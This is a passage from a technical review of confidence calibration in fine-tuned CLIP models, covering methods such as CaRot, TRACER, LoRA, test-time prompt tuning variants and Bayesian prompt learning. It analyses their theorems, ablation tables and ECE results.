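where $q$ is the teacher's probability for it. If the teacher gives 0.80, the loss is lowest at 0.85, whereas the contrastive loss alone would keep pushing toward 1. But the teacher follows the student. Once it also gives 0.85, the target rises to 0.89, and it continues toward 1 as training goes on. The limit on confidence therefore depends on the teacher staying well behind the student.

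### The theorem behind CaRot

Oh and colleagues derived the two added terms from an upper bound on calibration error under distribution shift. Their theorem concerns a binary classifier $h$ that outputs a number between 0 and 1. It measures the error $\varepsilon$ as the mean squared difference between $h$ and a calibrated predictor. With high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling term}$$

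Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after each feature has been normalized to mean zero and variance one. $\Delta$ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on both kinds of images. The sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. A second inequality bounds classification error in the same way.

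The theorem assumes that the classifier is a sum of functions, each of a single feature. It also assumes that each feature on its own has the same distribution on training and shifted images, and that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian. Distillation is meant to reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, and the orthogonality term is meant to raise $\sigma_{\min}$.

However, the bound is too loose to rule out any possible value of the error. Scaling each feature to variance one puts ones on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so its $d$ singular values add up to $d$ and the smallest is at most one. The term $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is therefore at least $d$, so the bound is at least 512 for ViT-B/16, regardless of training. The error on the left is a mean squared difference between numbers from 0 to 1, so it is at most 1 for any classifier.

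The bound becomes uninformative at one step of the proof. Let $a$ be the disagreement between two classifiers on shifted images and $b$ their disagreement on training images, with $a$ at least as large as $b$. The proof replaces $a - b$ with the larger quantity $a/b$, which is always at least 1, even though $a - b$ can never exceed 1.

An appendix lists conditions under which the bound would be tight. One of them amounts to $a = b^2/(b-1)$, which is negative whenever $b$ is between 0 and 1, so no real pair of classifiers can meet it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound "seems quite loose" in high dimensions and rely on experiments to support their argument.

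An earlier step makes a separate mistake by applying the triangle inequality to squared differences, which don't always satisfy it. For predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1, the squared difference between the first and last is 1, but the squared differences between adjacent predictions add up to only 0.5. The theorem's inequality is still true, but only because its right-hand side is so large.

The supporting experiment used 111 small networks trained on artificial data with 1,000 features. Models with a larger $\sigma_{\min}$ and lower ECE on the training distribution tended to have lower error after a shift. In the best models of each type, the orthogonality term alone cut ECE after the shift from 24.77% to 17.81%, distillation alone cut it to 17.20%, and both together cut it to 15.96%. These results suggest that $\sigma_{\min}$ and ECE on the training distribution can matter, but they don't test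 the theorem. The theorem assumes that each feature keeps its distribution, and the shift changed the averages of 400 input features. The reported values of $\sigma_{\min}$ also range from 2.1 to 6.6, although $\sigma_{\min}$ as defined in the theorem cannot exceed one.

### What does the work in CaRot

On ImageNet, Oh and colleagues added the terms one at a time to standard fine-tuning and to FLYP. The figures are percentages, and the averages are over the five shifted sets.

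| Main loss | Added terms | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 8.84 | 57.50 | 21.86 |
| Cross-entropy | Orthogonality | 8.74 | 59.10 | 20.51 |
| Cross-entropy | Distillation | 6.01 | 60.73 | 16.98 |
| Cross-entropy | Both | 6.34 | 60.11 | 17.62 |
| Contrastive | None | 6.35 | 59.40 | 18.36 |
| Contrastive | Orthogonality | 6.51 | 59.51 | 18.03 |
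| Contrastive | Distillation | 5.23 | 62.28 | 7.72 |
| Contrastive | Both (CaRot) | 4.70 | 62.55 | 7.91 |

Distillation accounts for the whole improvement in calibration under distribution shift. Adding it to the contrastive loss cuts shifted ECE from 18.36% to 7.72%, and adding the orthogonality term brings no further reduction. When Oh and colleagues directly rewarded a larger smallest singular value, shifted ECE was 7.70%, practically the same as with distillation alone. The smallest singular value, which is central to the theorem, therefore seems to have little to do with CaRot's calibration on real images, although the orthogonality term may help slightly on ImageNet itself.

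Distillation works much better with the contrastive loss than with cross-entropy, where it leaves an ECE of 17% under distribution shift. The experiments don't show why, but it may help that the teacher's targets in the contrastive version constrain the text encoder as well as the image encoder.

Recovered accuracy explains only part of the improvement in calibration. Under distribution shift, distillation raised FLYP's accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered its ECE by 10.6 points, so about three quarters of the ECE reduction must have another cause, most likely lower confidence. Label smoothing also lowers confidence, by moving a fixed share of the target probability from the correct answer to the others. Combined with the contrastive loss and the orthogonality term, it reduced ECE under shift to 12.62%, while accuracy stayed at about 59.6%. Distillation under the same conditions reduced ECE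 to 7.91%. Its targets vary from image to image, and it also improves accuracy.

Raising the weight on the distillation term from 1 to 2 lowered ECE on shifted images from 9.97% to 7.81% but raised ImageNet ECE from 3.88% to 6.34%. Someone tuning this weight for the lowest ImageNet ECE would therefore choose 1, and ECE on shifted images would be about two points higher than with a weight of 2.

### TRACER's slower teacher

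*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu et al., 2026) argues that CaRot's teacher converges to the student too quickly. The step sizes above support this. Ten epochs take about 25,000 steps, so the teacher is updated 50 times. By the end, the original CLIP and the first tenth of training together contribute less than 1% to its weights. In training runs on ImageNet, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues found that the difference between such a teacher's predictions and its student's shrank steadily.

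The TRACER method uses a teacher that averages the student's weights over all of training, counting the beginning and end more heavily. The first and last tenths of training each contribute about a fifth of the final average. TRACER keeps the contrastive loss, uses four distillation terms and drops the orthogonality constraint.

Under distribution shift, TRACER with ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 64.07% and an ECE of 7.3%, compared with 62.54% and 7.9% for CaRot. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower, at 82.76% against 83.15%. The ECE figures for CaRot and the other baselines match those of Oh and colleagues, so they were probably copied rather than replicated. The accuracy gain is also larger than the drop in ECE, so it could account for the better calibration.

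With ResNet-50, TRACER's apparent advantage over CaRot probably comes from a copying error. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report average ECEs under distribution shift of 18.07% for TRACER and 21.09% for CaRot. Oh and colleagues had reported 17.14% for CaRot, but their detailed table repeats the ImageNet-A value of 34.35% in the ImageNet-Sketch column. Averaging the row with that repeated value gives exactly 21.09%. If the 17.14% average is right, CaRot was slightly better calibrated than TRACER.

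TRACER's most useful result may be its test of different distillation weights. At a weight of 5, ECE under distribution shift was 6.70%, below zero-shot CLIP's 7.4%, and accuracy was 63.60%, five points above zero-shot. But ImageNet ECE rose from 4.09% at a weight of 0.5 to 6.31%, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 81.08%. The same trade-off between performance under shift and performance on ImageNet appears with a different teacher.

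### Why zero-shot figures differ

Whether these methods match zero-shot CLIP depends on which zero-shot figure one uses. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Oh and colleagues report an ECE of 5.70%, while the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues reports 1.86%. Oh and colleagues average the text embeddings of 80 prompt templates, whereas Wang and colleagues use one hand-written template. Their accuracies, 68.33% and 66.73% respectively, fit this explanation for the gap.

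Averaging templates can raise or lower confidence. The average of 80 different unit vectors has a length below one, and rescaling it to length one enlarges every logit. If the length was 0.9, logits of 30, 29 and 27 would grow by a ninth, and confidence would rise from 0.71 to 0.73. But averaging also evens out gaps between logits that are due to a single template's wording, which can lower confidence. Differences in binning may also contribute.

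Splitting the classes also changes the figure. Wang and colleagues (2024) report 1.51% for the first half of the ImageNet classes and 2.09% for the second. (The 3.58% given for the first half in one table is their average over 11 datasets.) On the four ImageNet variants, Ahamed and colleagues report an average of 3.92% for base classes, while studies that use all the classes and a single template find 4.8% to 5.0%.

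How CaRot's calibration compares with that of zero-shot CLIP depends on how many templates CLIP uses. CaRot's average ECE on the four variants is 7.20%, about the same as CLIP's 7.27% with 80 templates but clearly higher than its 4.79% with one. Someone who cares more about calibration than accuracy could therefore use the original model with a single template, but would lose about seven points of accuracy on those sets.

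### FLYP on new classes

Full fine-tuning also causes overconfidence on classes absent from training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with FLYP on the base classes of the 11 datasets and found an average ECE of 13.27% on the new classes, close to CoOp's 13.84%. The two methods differed more on some individual datasets. On DTD, a texture dataset, FLYP had an ECE of 12.30% and CoOp 26.86%. On SUN397, a scene dataset, FLYP had 21.72% and CoOp 13.70%. Both methods had their highest ECE on FGVCAircraft, where FLYP reached 36.52%.

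Distance-aware calibration lowered FLYP's ECE on all 11 datasets, but the average fell only to 10.40%, compared with 7.00% for CoOp. On Flowers102, FLYP's ECE fell slightly, from 20.58% to 19.09%. FLYP also changes the image embeddings, which the correction does not account for, so any overconfidence from that change remains.

### Low-rank updates and federated training

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way to change the encoders. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction:

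$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows. Training then adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The low rank limits how training can change the matrix, so LoRA might preserve more of CLIP's calibration than full fine-tuning.

*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (Singha, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2025) compared LoRA with prompt learning in federated training, where several clients, such as hospitals, train on their own images and send only the trained parameters to a server. The server averages the parameters and returns the result for another round. Each client had a different mix of classes.

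The experiments covered three settings. In the first, 100 clients each held part of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. In the second, the clients held images in different styles from three collections. In the third, some classes in five datasets were held out. PromptFL is the federated version of CoOp, and FedPHA is a later prompt method. DoRA and VeRA are variants of LoRA. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, while VeRA trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices. All figures are percentages.

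| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | Styles accuracy | Styles ECE | Held-out classes accuracy | Held-out classes ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 72.43 | 9.27 | 91.25 | 2.87 | 82.98 | 4.11 |
| FedPHA | 74.23 | 8.91 | 92.87 | 2.29 | 54.97 | 16.03 |
| LoRA | 83.70 | 6.70 | 93.11 | 2.37 | 86.25 | 3.91 |
| DoRA | 83.18 | 6.88 | 93.11 | 1.88 | 86.40 | 3.70 |
| VeRA | 72.84 | 10.57 | 91.03 | 3.29 | 82.20 | 5.61 |

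LoRA is clearly better calibrated than the prompt methods only on CIFAR-100, where it is also 11 points more accurate than PromptFL. On the other two tests, the best prompt method has an ECE within 0.2 points of LoRA's. VeRA looks worse than PromptFL on all three tests, but its CIFAR-100 result is uncertain because another table in the same paper reports 80.95% accuracy and 7.72% ECE for what appears to be the same experiment.

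Singha and colleagues also conclude that federated training itself harms calibration. With CoOp on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 1.93% in ordinary training to 9.27% in federated training. However, they computed ECE separately for each client and averaged the results. If the 10,000 test images were divided among 100 clients, each had only about 100, few enough for chance alone to inflate ECE by several points. This inflation is smaller for more accurate models, which could also explain part of LoRA's lead. Computing ECE on all the clients' predictions together would remove most of the inflation.

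Their theoretical argument bounds the difference in calibration between the federated model and one trained on all the data in one place. The bound is the distance between the two models' parameters multiplied by how sensitive the logits are to those parameters. It is tighter for LoRA than for prompts only if this product is smaller for LoRA, which low rank alone does not guarantee. None of the ten datasets is ImageNet, so the study also doesn't show whether LoRA would avoid the overconfidence that standard fine-tuning shows on the ImageNet variants.

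## Prompt tuning at test time without labels

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts CLIP's prompt separately for each test image, without labels, by making the model more certain of its answer. Accuracy rises by a point or two, but calibration error roughly doubles or increases even more. Most remedies spread the text embeddings of the classes apart, although a wider spread was associated with overconfidence in CoOp. A 2026 method based on temperature scaling calibrates about as well as these remedies and keeps all of TPT's accuracy.

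### One gradient step per image

TPT starts from a hand-written prompt such as "a photo of a" and makes 64 views of the test image, nearly all of them randomly altered. CLIP classifies every view, and TPT keeps the tenth with the lowest entropy, about six views. If $S$ is the set of views kept and $p^{(i)}_k$ is the probability of class $k$ for view $i$, the loss is the entropy of their average prediction:

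$$L_{\text{TPT}} = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p^{(i)}_k$$

TPT takes one gradient step on the prompt vectors, classifies the original image with the new prompt, and resets the prompt for the next image. The step can correct a mistake if CLIP's predictions for the confident views agree on a different class from the one it first predicted for the original.

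*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the 11 datasets. With ResNet-50, average accuracy rose from 56.04% to 58.06% and ECE from 5.38% to 11.31%. With ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 63.95% to 65.19% and ECE from 4.33% to 11.30%. Because accuracy rose, the increases in ECE must come from higher confidence. On Caltech101, where zero-shot CLIP is underconfident, ECE instead fell from 5.91% to 4.36% with ViT-B/16.

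### Why wrong answers gain confidence too

The loss contains no label, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. For a single view with entropy $H$, a gradient step that could move the logits freely would change them by

$$\Delta z_k \propto p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

This raises the logit of every class with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. The most probable class is always above that threshold, unless several classes tie for first.

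In the running example, the logits 30, 29 and 27 give probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the threshold is 0.49. A step of size one raises the first logit by 0.26 and lowers the other two, so confidence rises from 0.71 to 0.78. The result is the same even if the second class is correct, whereas cross-entropy with that label would lower the first logit and raise the second.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* by measuring entropy before and after the step. Entropy fell by an average of 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.44 for wrong ones. On the texture dataset DTD, the tuned model's mean confidence in its wrong answers was 61%.

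A second tuning step makes calibration worse. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Jang, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 11.67% after one step and 18.90% after two on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, while accuracy stayed at about 64.6%.

### C-TPT and the spread of text embeddings

The first remedy came from comparing hand-written prompts. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, tried 80 templates and found that some had similar accuracy but very different ECE. The image embeddings were the same each time, so the difference had to come from the text embeddings. They measured dispersion, the average distance of the class embeddings from their mean $\bar t$:

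$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert t_k - \bar t\,\rVert$$

Among templates within 3% of the best accuracy on each dataset, higher dispersion was associated with lower ECE, with an average correlation of −0.70 for ResNet-50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16. C-TPT therefore rewards dispersion during tuning by minimizing $L_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda D$, with $\lambda = 50$.

With ResNet-50, C-TPT cut TPT's average ECE from 11.7% to 6.20% at almost the same accuracy. With ViT-B/16, ECE fell from 11.6% to 5.13% and accuracy from 65.0% to 64.8%. C-TPT also had a lower average ECE than TPT with a temperature fitted on labelled ImageNet images. However, zero-shot CLIP was still better calibrated than C-TPT, with an ECE of 5.61% with ResNet-50 and 4.43% with ViT-B/16.

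### Orthogonality and angular diversity

High dispersion does not guarantee that every class is far from the others. If four classes form two tight pairs pointing in opposite directions, their mean is near zero and $D$ is near its maximum of 1, but the classes in each pair almost coincide. Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, therefore penalize the similarity of each pair of classes:

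$$L = L_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda \lVert TT^\top - I \rVert^2$$

The rows of $T$ are the text embeddings, so $TT^\top$ contains their cosine similarities. The penalty is zero when the embeddings of all classes are at right angles to each other. With $\lambda = 18$, average ECE was 4.23% for ViT-B/16 and 5.45% for ResNet-50.

To support the idea, they split the images of a flower dataset by how similar TPT had made the text embeddings. TPT's ECE was 15.97% for the high-similarity half and 9.45% for the low-similarity half. But accuracy was also 16 points lower in the high-similarity half, which could explain the whole difference in ECE.

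In a 512-dimensional space, the 1,000 ImageNet classes cannot all be at right angles to one another. Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025), in *A-TPT*, a paper published at ICLR 2026, instead maximize the angle between each class and its nearest neighbour, averaged over classes:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_{k\neq j}\theta_{jk}$$

This is nearly the same as M-PFT's separation term, but uses angles instead of cosine similarities. They report the lowest errors of the three dispersion methods, 2.61% for ViT-B/16 and 2.92% for ResNet-50. When Liang and colleagues reran the method, they got 4.33% and 4.55%. For ViT-B/16, more than half of the gap comes from DTD, EuroSAT and FGVCAircraft.

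In *SoC*, Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) object that some classes ought to be close. EuroSAT contains both annual and permanent crop land, which look alike, and O-TPT was overconfident when it confused similar classes like these. Their method, SoC, pushes very similar classes apart less strongly.

Their theoretical argument is faulty, however. It derives a minimum confidence that is supposed to hold for every image and to rise as the class embeddings move apart. For two classes with a cosine similarity of 0.9, this minimum would be above 99.99%, but an image equally similar to both gets a confidence of 50%. The bound holds only if the image embedding is identical to the embedding of the predicted class.

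Fillioux and colleagues argue that O-TPT pushes the most similar classes apart hardest, while Ahamed and colleagues argue that its push vanishes for nearly identical ones. Ahamed and colleagues are right if the embeddings have fixed length. The penalty for two classes whose embeddings are at an angle $\theta$ is proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, so its slope is proportional to $\sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees and zero at 0. Fillioux and colleagues reach the opposite result because their calculation does not rescale the embeddings to length one after the update.

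### Setting a temperature without labels

Liang and colleagues return to temperature scaling. TPT changes accuracy only slightly, so they reason that zero-shot CLIP's confidence should still be about right. As a first test, they kept TPT's predicted class for each image but reported the zero-shot confidence. The result was better calibrated than C-TPT but worse than SoC.

Their method, confidence-based temperature scaling (CoTS), finds a temperature for each test image after the TPT step. It uses the most confident altered views, without the original image, and minimizes the average squared difference between the tuned model's confidence and zero-shot CLIP's:

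$$T^* = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{i \in S'}\Bigl(\max_k \hat p^{(i)}_k(T) - \max_k p^{(i)}_{k,0}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $S'$ is the set of selected views, $\hat p^{(i)}(T)$ is the tuned prediction after dividing its logits by $T$, and $p^{(i)}_{k,0}$ is the zero-shot probability. The temperature that restores the zero-shot confidence differs between views, so $T^*$ is a compromise. CoTS then divides the original image's tuned logits by $T^*$, which leaves the predicted class unchanged.

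The table gives averages over the 11 datasets from the runs by Liang and colleagues, in percent.

| Method | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.95 | 4.33 | 56.04 | 5.38 |
| TPT | 65.19 | 11.30 | 58.06 | 11.31 |
| C-TPT | 64.57 | 5.23 | 57.69 | 6.44 |
| O-TPT | 64.05 | 4.77 | 57.36 | 5.67 |
| A-TPT | 64.12 | 4.33 | 57.30 | 4.55 |
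| SoC | 63.95 | 4.31 | 56.19 | 5.50 |
| CoTS | 65.19 | 4.28 | 58.06 | 5.04 |

The main benefit of CoTS is that it keeps TPT's accuracy. Its ECE with ViT-B/16 is nearly the same as that of A-TPT and SoC, and A-TPT is better calibrated with ResNet-50. But O-TPT, A-TPT and SoC lose most or all of TPT's accuracy gain with ViT-B/16, so zero-shot CLIP would give nearly the same results without any tuning. SaLS, which restores the zero-shot logit range, also keeps TPT's accuracy, but its ECE with ViT-B/16 is 9.94%.

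On the four ImageNet variants, the choice between CoTS and A-TPT is less clear. CoTS kept TPT's accuracy of 60.74% and cut ECE from 11.90% to 5.30%, while A-TPT had lower accuracy (58.20%) but also lower ECE (4.34%). A version of CoTS that also averages predictions over the views raised accuracy to 62.95%, with an ECE of 5.38%.

CoTS has a clearer advantage when tuning starts from a prompt learned with CoOp. In that setting, average ECE on the 11 datasets was 17.46% for TPT, 9.29% for A-TPT, 8.43% for O-TPT and 5.61% for CoTS. Ahamed and colleagues had reported 3.63% for A-TPT with CoOp on ten of these datasets, another large disagreement between the two teams' results.

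Like other corrections that copy zero-shot confidence, CoTS also copies its errors. On Caltech101, it raised TPT's ECE from 4.36% to 6.13%.

One result suggests that the temperature search stops before it converges. When Liang and colleagues used only the original image to set the temperature, ECE was higher than when they substituted the zero-shot confidence. Some temperature can always match that confidence, so the two results should have been the same. The search takes 50 gradient steps, which may be too few, and this could explain part of the apparent benefit of using altered views.

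### Changing the objective or the starting prompt

Choi and colleagues replace TPT's loss instead of correcting its effects. They point out that TPT lowers the entropy of the altered views but takes its answer from the original image. The views and the original image gave different predicted classes for 20.9% of images. Their loss pulls the original image's prediction toward the average over the views and does not directly reward confidence. Before averaging, they divide each view's logits by a temperature that falls from 10 to 0.1 as confidence rises. This sharpens predictions with a confidence above about 91% and softens the rest.

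Jang and colleagues keep TPT's loss but change the starting prompt. Before testing, they train a prompt whose text embeddings stay close to the original ones and change little when small random noise is added to the prompt.

On the ten datasets other than ImageNet, with ViT-B/16, Choi and colleagues report average accuracy of 65.71% and ECE of 3.65%, and Jang and colleagues report 65.37% and 4.13%. Both look slightly better than CoTS, which averages 64.82% and 4.37% on the same datasets, but the figures come from separate runs. The accuracy gain that Jang and colleagues report over TPT comes entirely from EuroSAT, where their method reached 50.66% and TPT reached 42.4%.

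### Does wider spread help or hurt calibration?

CoOp training widened the spacing between text embeddings, and the model became overconfident on new classes. In the test-time experiments, however, wider spacing was associated with better calibration. The two sets of experiments held different factors fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What changed the spread | Result of wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
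| Hand-written templates | Encoders, images, accuracy to within 3% | Wording | Lower ECE |
| C-TPT and TPT | Encoders, images, one step per image | A loss added to the entropy loss | Lower ECE, similar or lower accuracy |
| CoOp and zero-shot CLIP | Encoders, images | 200 passes over labelled base classes | Higher ECE and lower accuracy on new classes |

In each of these comparisons, something besides the spread also changes. CoOp's training also lowers accuracy on new classes, and C-TPT's spread comes from a loss that works against the one that raises confidence.

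The two findings may not conflict for hand-written templates. If templates with tightly packed embeddings make CLIP underconfident, spreading the embeddings would raise confidence, as it seems to under CoOp, and so improve calibration. Results on Caltech101 fit this account. With ResNet-50, Ahamed and colleagues found an ECE of 5.66% for the template "a", where the average angle to the nearest class was 37 degrees. For "the nearest shape in this image is", the angle was 26 degrees and ECE was 10.84%. A plot of signed errors for the 80 templates would show whether those with tightly packed embeddings do make CLIP underconfident.

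This cannot explain why C-TPT and O-TPT help, because TPT is mostly overconfident and these methods must lower its confidence. To test whether the spread itself is responsible, Jang and colleagues applied O-TPT's spreading loss and the entropy loss in separate steps. ECE was 11.78% when the spreading step came first and 12.60% when it came second, no better than the 11.67% of plain TPT. When both losses were applied in the same step, ECE was 4.46%.

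They attribute the benefit of the joint step to flatter minima, meaning prompts around which the entropy loss changes little. Their measurements only partly support this. An optimizer designed to find flat minima reduced their sharpness measure to 1.12, slightly below O-TPT's 1.16, but gave an ECE of 9.78%.

A simpler possible explanation is that AdamW's first step moves each parameter by about the same amount, however large the gradient is. A heavily weighted spreading loss therefore weakens the effect of the entropy loss in a joint step, whereas the entropy loss keeps its full effect in a separate step. The spreading gradient is also the same for every image, because each image starts from the same prompt. If this gradient dominated completely, all images would end up with the same prompt. This would explain why the accuracy of O-TPT and SoC with ViT-B/16 falls back to almost exactly the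 zero-shot level. Repeating the comparison with plain gradient descent would test this explanation, because the entropy loss would then keep its full effect in a joint step too.

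## Bayesian and ensemble methods

With sixteen training images per class, many context vectors fit the data about equally well, as do many sets of adapter weights. CoOp keeps only the solution its training reaches. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over the plausible solutions, and ensembles keep several of them. Both usually average the resulting predictions, which should lower confidence on images where the solutions disagree. This seems well suited to new classes, where there are no training images to resolve the disagreement. But most studies applying it to prompts report only accuracy, and one Bayesian adapter that improved calibration made the model more confident.

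### What averaging does to confidence

Suppose two learned prompts fit the training images equally well but assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the same class for one test image. Their average is 0.7. If the class is correct, the averaged prediction has a cross-entropy loss of 0.36, while the two prompts have losses of 0.11 and 0.69, or 0.40 on average. The cross-entropy loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average loss of the individual predictions.

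For confidence, the corresponding inequality for $M$ prompts is

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p^{(m)}_k$$

Averaging the prompts' probabilities makes the ensemble less confident than its members are on average only where they choose different classes. When all prompts favour the same class, the ensemble's confidence equals the average of their confidences. With two classes, if one prompt gives a class 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the ensemble's confidence is 0.7, the average of the two. If the second prompt instead gives that class 0.2 and the other class 0.8, the ensemble's confidence is 0.55, while the members' average is 0.85. If training on base classes makes every prompt confident in the same wrong name, the ensemble will be as overconfident as its members. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, so an ensemble of well-calibrated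 models can be underconfident.

Some methods average text embeddings instead of probabilities, which is roughly the same as averaging logits. In the two-class example, averaging logits gives a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.70.

### Bayesian prompt learning

Derakhshani, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Prompt Learning for Image-Language Model Generalization*, add a random vector $r$ to each of the learned context vectors, so the prompt for class $k$ becomes

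$$[u_1 + r,\; u_2 + r,\; \dots,\; u_L + r,\; c_k]$$

A small network reads the image embedding $v$ and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q(r \mid v)$. The exact probability of a label is an average over all possible $r$, which has no closed form. Training therefore maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log p(y \mid v) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\bigl[\log p(y \mid v, r)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(r \mid v)\,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr)$$

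The first term favors prompts that classify the image correctly. The second keeps $q$ close to the prior, a standard normal distribution. A coordinate of $r$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ adds a penalty of $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so the distribution cannot collapse to a single prompt. To draw a sample, the method computes $r = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ from standard normal noise $\epsilon$, which lets gradients reach $\mu$ and $\sigma$. At test time, it draws several vectors, computes the class probabilities with each, and averages the probabilities.

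This prior contains no information about class names, whether base or new. It restricts only $r$ and leaves the vectors $u$ free, so it doesn't keep the prompt near the original one. It also contains little information about which prompts work. On the new classes of five datasets, a single draw from the prior averaged 33.8% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for a single draw from the learned distribution.

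Ten to 20 draws are enough: average accuracy on the five datasets was 64.0% with ten draws, 64.8% with 20 and 65.2% with 80. Using the mean of the distribution as a single prompt gave 60.8%, so averaging over 20 draws added four points. Three quarters of that gain came from EuroSAT, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 74.8%.

Derakhshani and colleagues measured only accuracy. Across all 11 datasets, their method classified 74.94% of new-class images correctly, compared with 63.22% for CoOp, 71.69% for CoCoOp and 74.22% for zero-shot CLIP. Without EuroSAT, zero-shot CLIP is slightly more accurate than their method, at 75.2% against 74.9%, so the method mostly recovers accuracy that CoOp loses. That alone should reduce overconfidence on new classes, since lost accuracy was the larger part of CoOp's problem. Whether averaging reduces it further can't be determined from these results.

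The same paper compares its method with a plain ensemble, in which CoCoOp trains several prompts together and averages their text embeddings. The ensemble's average accuracy on the five datasets was 59.4%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary CoCoOp and 63.5% for the Bayesian method. Most of its gain over ordinary CoCoOp came from FGVCAircraft, and its accuracy on DTD was almost four points lower. Because the ensemble averages embeddings, these results don't show how averaging probabilities would perform.

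The Bayesian method takes a lot of computation because its prompts depend on the image. With 20 draws and the 500 new classes of ImageNet, the text encoder must process 10,000 prompts for each test image.

### Priors from images, and ProDA

A standard normal prior pulls every coordinate of the prompt toward zero, whatever the task. *Make Prompts Adaptable* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a prior built from the training images. The method first trains a network $\phi$ that turns an image embedding $v_i$ into a context vector, then uses a normal prior centred on the average of $\phi(v_i)$ over the training images.

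Their method, APP, represents the distribution over prompts by a few context vectors, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_M$, which it trains together:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \frac{h}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Bigl[K(\theta_i,\theta_j)\,\nabla V(\theta_j) - \nabla_{\theta_j} K(\theta_i,\theta_j)\Bigr]$$

Here $V$ is the cross-entropy loss plus the penalty from the prior, $h$ is the step size, and the kernel $K$ is large for vectors that are close together. The first term moves each vector downhill on the loss, using its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. The second pushes the vectors apart so they don't all converge to the same solution. For a test image, APP also mixes in text embeddings from the prompt that $\phi$ produces for that image, with a weight of 0.3 in the new-class tests.

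The prior still contains no information about new class names, because $\phi$ is trained on base-class images and labels. The mixing step adds information about the test image, much as CoCoOp does. With ResNet-50, accuracy was 83.0% on base classes and 65.8% on new ones, compared with 82.4% and 63.6% for ProDA. Four prompts were about as good as eight. On EuroSAT with one image per class, the prior and the repulsion together raised accuracy from 56.4% to 60.0%, but results varied by about two points between runs. Cho and colleagues report no calibration figures.

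APP was also compared with Bayesian prompt learning, which ran out of memory at a batch size of 128. On UCF101, with a batch size of one, the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy was 72.8% for Bayesian prompt learning and 73.3% for APP. APP reached 76.8% with the larger batch, so most of its advantage on UCF101 comes from using little enough memory to train in larger batches.

ProDA places its distribution on the text embeddings. It trains a collection of prompts, embeds every class name with each of them, and fits a normal distribution to the results. The logits for an image are then normally distributed too. The expected probability of the correct class $y$ has no closed form, but Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the loss:

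$$-\log \mathbb{E}[p_y] \;\le\; \log \sum_j \exp\Bigl(\bar z_j - \bar z_y + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(z_j - z_y)\Bigr)$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the mean logit of class $j$. In this bound, disagreement between prompts acts like extra evidence for the wrong class. If the gap between two logits has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the wrong class gains 2 logits, and training has to reduce the disagreement or widen the average gap.

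At test time, ProDA uses only the mean embedding of each class, so disagreement between prompts no longer affects confidence. Wang and colleagues found ProDA well calibrated on new classes before temperature scaling, but averaging probabilities cannot explain this result.

*ReBaPL* (Bendou, Ezzahir and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the training steps of an existing prompt method and alternates between large steps to search for new solutions and small steps to refine them. Each cycle ends with one or more sets of prompts. In later cycles, a repulsive force pushes the prompts away from earlier solutions that produce similar embeddings. The final prediction is the unweighted average of the predictions from all sets.

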